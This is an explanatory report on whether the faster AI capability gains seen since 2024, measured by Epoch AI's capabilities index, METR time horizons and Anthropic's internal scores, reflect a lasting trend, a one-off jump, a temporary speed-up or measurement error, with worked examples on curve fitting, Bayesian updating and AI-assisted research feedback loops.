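# Expert opinion on whether recent AI progress is a lasting trend or short-run variation

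## What does it mean to call faster AI progress a lasting trend?

Scores on tests of artificial intelligence (AI) have risen faster since 2024 than in the years before, and models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, began improving even faster after October 2025. Informed people disagree about what this means. The faster pace may continue, the field may have made a single jump and then resumed its earlier pace, or scores may return to the earlier trend line within a year.

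A speed-up is any period in which a measure of capability rises faster than before, regardless of cause or duration. It is a lasting trend if the underlying rate of progress has changed and that change continues over a stated future period. It is short-run variation if the departure from the old rate fades.

### How people measure AI capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, usually the share that a model gets right. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer measure further improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody can draw a long trend line through a saturated test and its harder replacement, because their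 scores are not comparable. Saturation can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86 percent, which left GPT-5 room for only a few points more. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with plenty of room left, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8 percent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. Both comparisons come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

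The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks (Epoch AI lists 41) into a single scale. Results from models that have taken several of the same tests show which tests are harder, and doing well on those raises a model's score more. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at every level of ability. It estimates the curves and the models' abilities together, so an old model's score can shift slightly when new results come in. The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models and changes in slope are meaningful. If the best models used to gain 7 points a year and now gain 14, the rate of progress on this scale has doubled. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable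 with the public ones, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It has to estimate the time for some tasks, including most of the longest. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent, and METR reads off the 80% time horizon in the same way. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even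 chance on every task of that length. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so people state their growth rate as a doubling time. If a horizon grows from one hour to two in seven months, and from two to four in the next seven, the second gain is twice as large in hours, but the rate of progress is the same. Progress has sped up only if the doubling time gets shorter. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

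With these measures in hand, observers have argued over trend and noise on at least four occasions:

- In 2024 companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).
- In August 2025 the release of GPT-5 set off talk of a slowdown, with New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times all running articles that suggested AI progress was stalling or might be.
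- In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, whose score stood so far above the earlier line that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took its title from the size of the gain.
- On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, with the estimate, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes, that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

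### Four hypotheses

"Trend or noise" offers two answers where there are at least four.

The rate of progress may have changed permanently. In that case, something lasting, such as AI systems now doing part of the research, lets companies improve their models faster, and the trend line stays steeper.

Progress may also make a one-off jump, in which capability rises to a new level and the old rate then resumes. This could happen if a company trained a far larger model than any before it, then improved the successors at the usual pace. The gain would be real and permanent, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it. If the whole gain seen with Mythos reflected a new rate, Forecasting AI Futures estimated, the 80% time horizon would double every one to two months, compared with every three to four months since 2024. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while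 one that doubles every four months grows 8-fold. If the gain was a one-off jump, eight months of progress arrived in two, and Anthropic's models will stay about six months ahead of their old schedule.

In a temporary speed-up, the rate of progress really rises, but only for a while. Suppose a new training method works well and takes up a small part of a company's computing budget. The company can increase spending on it tenfold in a year. Once the method takes up most of the budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget, and progress slows to something like its old rate.

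Finally, progress can appear to speed up because of measurement error, when capability is still rising at the same rate as before. METR can measure a model's capability accurately only if its test set includes tasks that the model fails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, double that of the previous leader from two months earlier, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded from these numbers that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. METR has since marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Release timing can also mislead, since two strong models released close together make a chart look steep.

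A jump and a steeper trend can occur together. For 2024, Epoch AI found that a jump plus a line two to three times as steep best predicted later results. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's November chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the points quite well. So an expert who answers "jump" and one who answers "trend" may hold nearly the same view and each report a different part of it.

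### A worked example

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. This example uses 7 months as the old doubling time and 4 months as the new one. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives 7 months as the rate since 2019, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". The table shows the best model's time horizon in hours at later dates, assuming it is one hour today.

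| What happens | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate throughout | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| Lasting change to the fast rate | 2.8 | 8.0 | 64 |
| Fast rate for six months, then the old rate | 2.8 | 5.1 | 16.8 |
| One-off jump of 56 percent in the first six months, old rate otherwise | 2.8 | 5.1 | 16.8 |
| Old rate, with a reading 56 percent too high at month six that METR later corrects | 2.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |

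After six months, every case except the first gives 2.8 hours. A jump would in theory appear as a step rather than a slope, but half a year brings only a few leading models, and with so few scattered points the two look much the same. The lasting change and the temporary speed-up follow the same curve up to month six, so no improvement in testing could separate them by then. To tell them apart, an observer has to wait longer or know something about the cause.

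By month 24, the horizon is nearly four times as long under the lasting change as under the temporary speed-up. At the fast rate, each calendar month brings as much progress as 1.75 months at the old rate. Six fast months therefore put the field four and a half months ahead of its old schedule, and that lead stays the same after the speed-up ends. Twenty-four fast months put it 18 months ahead, and the lead keeps growing. The jump and the temporary speed-up produce the same horizon by month 24, so the difference between them matters little to anyone planning two years out.

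The 56 percent in the last row is the gap between 1.8 and 2.8 hours (before rounding), and errors of that size happen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the models' time horizons. The estimate for GPT-5 rose 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The trend changed too, because the estimates did not all move by the same proportion. Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11 percent, two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The new figures for GPT-5 and the doubling time both lie inside the old confidence intervals. Six months of real speed-up at these rates has about as large an effect as changing the test did.

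### Measure, threshold and period

"The speed-up is lasting" is neither true nor false until someone names a measure, a threshold and a period.

Any measure of faster progress has to specify the success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 percent success, with a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but at 80 percent its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line at 50 percent and on it or slightly below at 80 percent. The choice of tasks matters too. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, but the analysis had only about a year of earlier data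 and could easily have missed one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of AI to argue that the length of real tasks at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

Whether a claim about faster progress is true can also depend on whether it covers the best model from any company or only Anthropic's best model. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that the 2024 speed-up occurred in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which had their own in late 2025.

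Whether a speed-up counts as lasting depends on how much faster than the old rate progress must be, and on the period over which it is measured. If the threshold is a doubling time below 5.5 months, halfway between 7 and 4, the temporary case from the table meets it over the first year, when the average doubling time is 5.1 months, but not over two years, when the average is 5.9. If measurement starts after the six fast months, the doubling time is 7 months and misses the threshold from the start. Two people could therefore agree on every data point, past and future, and still give opposite answers because one measured over one year and the other over two.

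A testable version of the claim that faster AI progress is a lasting trend might be that METR's highest published 50% time horizon for a public model will grow at least 21-fold between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a doubling time of 5.5 months or less. This can be tested only if METR still has tasks hard enough to measure that growth.

### Why people ask experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments on a defined question, usually as probabilities. People use it when there are too few past cases to estimate a probability by counting. Nobody can count how often speed-ups in AI have lasted two years, because there have been only one or two possible examples, and the outcome of the more recent one is still unknown.

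The chart does not show what caused the speed-up, how long that cause can last or what companies are about to try, and much of this knowledge is private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November report, and even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR had already tried asking for forecasts in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of how far AI might speed up AI research. At that time, measurement had made some progress, but considerable disagreement remained.

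A probability elicited from an expert is a judgment, not a measurement. Asking twenty experts who have all looked at the same six points on a graph does not produce more data points. Their answers can add information only where the experts know different things about the causes or reason better from what everyone can see.

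## What can the measurements settle on their own?

Trend lines fitted to test scores show fairly clearly that AI progress sped up in 2024. They are much weaker evidence about 2026, because the result depends on a few models and on where the analyst puts the bend in the line.

### Epoch AI's test of the 2024 speed-up

A curve with enough adjustable numbers will fit any set of past scores, so a close fit proves little. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore fitted each candidate curve to only the earlier scores and checked how well it predicted the later ones.

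The study used four measures. One was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. Another was METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two itself, a maths index from several mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML, the coding test without outside tools. On each measure it tried eight curves, where *y* is the score and *t* the time in years:

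| Curve | Equation | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A jump, a new rate or both with reasoning models |
| Line with a possible bend | One or two straight segments | At most one change of rate, at the date that fits best |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual steepening |
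| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steepening by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Steepening that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Steepening by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Steepening without limit as *t* nears *t*₀ |

Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who knows only what has come out so far. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. It then added the next observation and repeated the process, continuing through the data. The other measures started at different dates, from January 2024 for the time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML, because each curve needed at least four or five points.

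Epoch AI ranked the curves by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 1, 1 and 4 points give about 2.4, more than their plain average of 2, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. The main ranking used predictions up to six months ahead. Epoch AI chose that limit before comparing the results, which kept it from picking a horizon that favoured a particular curve.

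With so little data, one unusual model could change which curve ranked first, so Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these reruns was included among the "best-performing" curves. Epoch AI describes this leave-one-out check as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. The main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, including one that drew a straight line between successive records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

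Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Across all three, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. On any single measure, though, several of the steepening curves did about as well. A new straight line and a hyperbola can look alike over two years of data but give very different forecasts. The study is therefore good evidence that progress got faster, but it doesn't show whether progress is still getting faster.

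Cross-validation keeps later scores from influencing the fitted numbers, but not from influencing the choice of curves. Epoch AI chose its eight curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. Hardly anyone in January 2024 would have proposed a separate line for them. However, the split follows a known change in how companies build models, so nobody had to search the chart for a point where the trend changed. That change had several parts. Within a few months, companies began using more computing power to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and had models write out their reasoning. The fit can show when progress sped up, but it cannot separate the effects of these changes.

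On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. But there were so few scores from before reasoning models that the comparison had a low chance of detecting a real change.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have worked hard on both. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The three measures also draw on many of the same leading models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

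### The ECI since the study

Epoch AI refitted the two ECI lines to data from 1 September 2026. The line for non-reasoning models rises 6 points a year and is fitted to ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and is fitted to 13 models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost five points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Both the jump and the steeper slope remain in the newer data.

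The 13 models are typically a little over one point from their line, and the farthest, GPT-5 Pro, is about two points below it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gives it a score of 174. That is six points above the line's value of 168 for that date, or about five months of progress at the current rate.

Even so, the score is only at the edge of the range the old trend predicts. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model runs from about 164 to 174 at that date. The interval is this wide because the scores are uncertain (Fable 5's own interval runs from 159 to 166), and Epoch AI accounted for that by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index. If the old trend still holds, about one record in twenty should land above the interval. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra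 at real work?* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, which makes a fluke in one company's scores less likely.

Whether this looks like another speed-up depends on the start date. Each rate below is the simple difference between the best public scores at two dates.

| From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 21 |
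| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Fable 5, still the best model in the data of 1 September 2026 | 2 |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 28 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 17 |

An observer in April could have announced an acceleration, in September a stall and in November an acceleration again.

We can use the standard error of a fitted slope to judge how much data we need before relying on it. If scores scatter around the true line by *s* points, the standard error is *s* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where the *t* are the release dates in years and *t̄* is their average. The error is smaller when the dates are more spread out. If *s* is 1.2 points, roughly the scatter of the 13 models, and a new record is set every two months, the standard error is 3.2 points per year after six months of data, 1.4 after one year and 0.5 after two.

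The true slope usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, though with so few points the range should be somewhat wider. A doubling of the rate from 14 to 28 would therefore show up within half a year, while a rise of a quarter, to 17.5, would take a year or more to detect. These times are for the favourable case, in which the analyst knows when the rate changed and each model's error is independent of the others. Errors are not independent when the benchmarks have become too easy for all the newest models.

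### METR's doubling time depends on the start date

Moving the start of the fit changes the estimated doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon more than replacing the test set did. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates the doubling time over three periods, with both the old and new test sets. The last column converts the estimates from the new test set into growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time, old test set | Doubling time, new test set | Growth per year, new test set |
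|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row is the same for both test sets partly because METR carried over its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The horizon has probably grown faster since 2023 than over the whole period, because the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time from 2023 onward, with the new tasks, is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the whole-period estimate of 196 days. METR gives no interval for the fits from 2024, which use even fewer models. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and 11 of those 14 had set records.

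The new test set was an improvement, with 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of those 31 tasks under timed conditions. METR also thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would mean the two versions measure slightly different things.

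The online post *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the new estimates as a doubling about every three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. Its author guessed that growth would slow to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. One commenter thought the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier growth rate after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, though the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. If the two horizons have diverged after years of moving together, noise in the recent 50% estimates is one possible reason.

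Time-horizon measurements should have been able to test that guess during 2026, but the tasks became too easy for the models. Taken literally, the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 means that the best horizon may have shrunk slightly or grown elevenfold in two months. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as insisting that the measurement was extremely noisy.

As of September 2026, the last model METR had added to its public list was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May. METR wrote in an update on 20 November 2026 that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

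### Two breakpoints for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's own figures for Mythos Preview show how much the choice of breakpoint can matter. In the system card, the technical report that came with the model, Anthropic fitted two straight segments to its AECI scores. It used only models that had raised the company's record, placed the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures lists the slopes behind those two figures, in points a year:

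| Bend placed at | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later one more than doubles because only one record-setting model, Mythos Preview, follows Opus 4.6, and it came 61 days later. A slope based on one new model depends heavily on when that model is announced. If Anthropic had waited another 61 days to announce the same model with the same score, the later slope would have been roughly 34 instead of 67.4.

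The score is also uncertain. Anthropic recalculated the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of its benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so they gave little information about how far its ability exceeded their difficulty. Anthropic was most concerned about the selection of benchmarks, since another reasonable set could have raised or lowered the result. The company reported the bend but said it did not know whether the trend would continue.

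Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, fell on the old trend line, but it is a poor test of whether Mythos Preview's jump will last. Forecasting AI Futures regards the jump as a likely outlier, though it also mentions leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of larger models. If so, a smaller model's result is weak evidence of where the next large one will fall.

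Even with more models, analysts must choose which ones to count and which baseline to use. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that estimate includes unreleased models. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Mythos. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

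### How much should a bend change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone gives a lasting trend a probability of 40% and then sees a bend in a chart. Suppose such a bend would appear in 60% of cases if the trend were lasting and in 20% if it were not. The bend is then three times as likely under a lasting trend. This factor of three, called a likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the factor of 3. A prior probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which become 6 to 3, or 2 to 1. That is a probability of 67%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 cases, 40 have a lasting trend, and 24 of those show a bend. Of the other 60 cases, 12 show a bend. So 24 of the 36 cases with a bend, or two thirds, have a lasting trend.

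The 20% figure applies only if the analyst chose the date of the bend before looking at the data. An analyst who tries several dates and reports the best one has several chances to find a bend in a series whose trend never changed. The table is based on the assumption that each wrong date has an independent 20% chance of producing a false bend, and that the right date, if there is one, has a 60% chance of producing a bend.

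| Dates tried | Chance of a bend if the trend is lasting | Chance of a bend otherwise | Factor | Probability of a lasting trend, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 49% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 89% | 1.1 | 41% |

Finding a bend after trying ten dates is almost no evidence that the trend changed, because the search would probably have found one anyway. Real cases are less extreme, because neighbouring dates share most of their data, so ten of them amount to fewer than ten separate chances, and because a very large bend is unlikely to arise by luck however many dates one tries. But anyone who put a breakpoint just before Mythos Preview after noticing that it was above the line should use a factor well below three.

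Analysts can recover some of the lost strength by measuring how often their own search raises a false alarm. Anthropic partly did this by refitting its whole scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It describes the check but does not say how many false alarms it found.

Another way is to fix the trend line first, then test it on models that nobody had seen when it was drawn. Epoch AI's September line used no data from after June 2026, so the November scores are a new test of it that doesn't require anyone to choose a breakpoint. Singling out Fable 5.2 because it scored so high still introduces some selection, but less than in the Mythos fits.

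### Why no fit can show that the cause will last

Even a breakpoint fixed in advance would rarely justify a factor of three, because "not a lasting trend" covers several possibilities. A one-off jump, a temporary speed-up and measurement error could each account for an equal share of the other 60%. A temporary speed-up bends the chart exactly as a lasting one does while it is under way, so the chance of seeing a bend is 60% in both cases. The chance might be 40% for a jump and 20% for measurement error.

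| Explanation | Before the bend | Chance of seeing the bend | After the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting trend | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Temporary speed-up | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| One-off jump | 20% | 40% | 17% |
| Measurement error | 20% | 20% | 8% |

After seeing the chart, this person thinks measurement error is less than half as likely as before. The probability of a lasting trend has risen, but only to 50%. It is still exactly twice the probability of a temporary speed-up, as it was at the start, so the chart has provided no evidence that the cause is lasting rather than temporary.

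Epoch AI's study has the same limit. A temporary speed-up needs two changes of rate, one up and one down, and none of the eight curves allows two. Adding a curve that does would not have helped during the fast period, because there would have been no data on the second change yet. METR had a similar difficulty with the logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Its early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. METR has seen no slowing in the time horizon, but that does not rule out a logistic curve, which shows no slowing until it nears its middle.

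Another year of data should be enough to tell whether Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump or part of a faster trend. If the best ECI score goes back to rising at the old rate of 14 points a year, it will reach about 188 in November 2027. If it keeps rising at 28 points a year, the rate between June and November 2026, it will reach about 202. That 14-point difference is far larger than the usual scatter. However, a score of 202 would not show that the faster rate will continue through 2028. That depends on what companies changed to achieve it and how much further they can push the same change, and benchmark scores don't measure either.

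## Why do informed people disagree about whether the speed-up will last?

Informed people disagree mostly about what caused the speed-up. Those who expect it to fade think it came from steps companies can take only once or only for a few years, such as moving much of their computing power into a new training method. Those who expect it to last think AI now does enough of the research to keep progress fast, and will do more each year. Until November 2026, nearly all the evidence about the causes was private, and much of it still is.

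### Growth that runs into a budget

*METR Time Horizons* forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, on the assumption that reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of computing power. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of a company's computing power and grows tenfold each year, while the company's total computing power triples each year, which is the current pace according to METR researcher Thomas Kwa. After three years reinforcement learning takes up 37 percent of the total. A fourth tenfold increase would need 123 percent, so from about then on it can only triple each year, as fast as the total grows. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to a model's score, progress from this source then slows by about half.

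A doubled pace could last three or four years and still be temporary. By November 2026 the ECI had not slowed, but the forecast period has another year left. The forecast also depends on no other method replacing reinforcement learning. If companies find another method that starts from a small share, they can repeat the process, and a series of temporary bursts would look like a lasting trend on a chart.

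The size of training runs raises a similar problem. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord found that, allowing for the jump, Anthropic's scores have grown only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Luisa Rodriguez, who presented METR's November findings in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. Dprkay's fit with a jump at the same point gave a figure of 1.63 times, so both results leave some speed-up that the jump doesn't explain.

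Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued in April that Mythos was on trend for a model of its size, but that the renewed ability to increase model size was effectively a break in the trend. That break lasts only as long as companies can pay for ever larger training runs. Revenue growth has helped them do so thus far. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

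Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up. Todd left open whether Anthropic could sustain anything like tenfold growth once it was the larger of the two. If it can't, the money for computing power will grow more slowly too.

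### Work that computers can grade

If AI has improved mostly on tasks that computers can grade, scores could rise quickly while most work changes little. Marcus made this argument about METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026. The chart covers only software tasks and uses a 50 percent success threshold, so it doesn't measure general ability or reliability. He also attributed much of the recent gain to tools around the models, such as code interpreters, rather than to larger models.

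There is direct evidence that AI can pass a test without doing the job acceptably. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed its tests. Naam finds a growing gap between benchmark forecasts and real work at OpenAI, and a similar gap at Google. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because it has released less. His evidence and METR's November findings therefore cover different companies, so both could be right.

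Benchmarks can also miss real gains. Rodriguez relays METR's point that AI's mathematics scores are not rising much faster than before, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

All this affects how much the speed-up matters more than how long it will last. But if AI research itself is mostly work that computers can grade, fast gains on gradable tasks could lead to further gains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is nearly true. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him comparing AI research to the kind of mathematics that models are already good at, where great persistence turns up many easy improvements that people had missed.

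### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does part of AI research, better models arrive sooner and can then do more of that research. The extreme form, in which each generation of AI builds the next without people, is called "recursive self-improvement".

Anthropic saw little sign of such a loop in April 2026. It interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. As Zvi pointed out at the time, this check covered only past work. Any effect of using Mythos itself would appear only months later.

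Estimates from outside the company were also modest. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online post published just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In a March survey, Anthropic staff had reported a median fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

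Kwa tried in July to get at the number without asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa started from a standard economic model in which research output is

*Y* = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1−*β*)

where *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share is one half and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the research per person.

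Kwa's result barely changes if the need for experiments and thinking limits the value of extra code. Kwa tested this by varying how well code can substitute for other work. If extra code were worth little, researchers would have shifted their time to other things, and AI would have to make coding more than 20 times faster to produce eight times the output in the remaining coding hours. The time saved would still make researchers about 2.75 times as productive.

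Other problems matter more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to about 2, though Kwa took the 1.83 figure from a small METR experiment and called it sketchy. Staff may also be producing code that hardly anyone needs. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, and others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

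A company whose researchers become 2.5 times as productive does not progress 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the increase in labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace requires them to be 3.5 times as productive.

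#### Will a boost from AI wear off?

Even a true doubling of research effort might not produce a lasting trend. Economists commonly assume that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so research effort has to keep growing just to hold the rate of progress steady. A single boost then wears off. Suppose research effort grows 1.6-fold a year without help from AI, which is Kwa's figure for the effect of tripling computing power. AI then doubles that effort once and adds nothing further. After *t* years, the pace relative to the old one is

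1 / (1 − ½ × 1.6^(−*t*))

Progress starts at twice the old rate but falls to 1.45 times that rate after one year, 1.24 times after two and 1.14 times after three. To keep progress at twice the old rate, AI's contribution has to grow 1.6-fold every year. Under Greenblatt's formula, each researcher's gain from AI must then grow about 2.35-fold a year, or 1.24-fold a quarter.

Kwa's data allow a rough check. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If we take square roots as before, the gain per researcher grew 1.5-fold in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.17-fold in the second. The first increase is well above the rate needed for a lasting doubling, and the second is slightly below it. Two quarters are very little data, and the figure for the second quarter of 2026 may cover only the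 early part of that quarter.

The gains from faster coding alone may also reach a ceiling. In one of Kwa's cases, where code is a fairly poor substitute for other research work, even instant coding would make researchers at most four times as productive. For AI's contribution to keep growing after that, as people who expect a lasting trend believe it will, AI has to help with other research work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

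#### Naam's argument against a runaway loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each gain in AI leads to a further gain *r* times as large. An initial gain of 1 then produces a total gain of 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. The loop sustains itself only if *r* is at least 1, so Naam's estimate implies that *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and that the loop adds only 11 to 25 percent to any initial gain.

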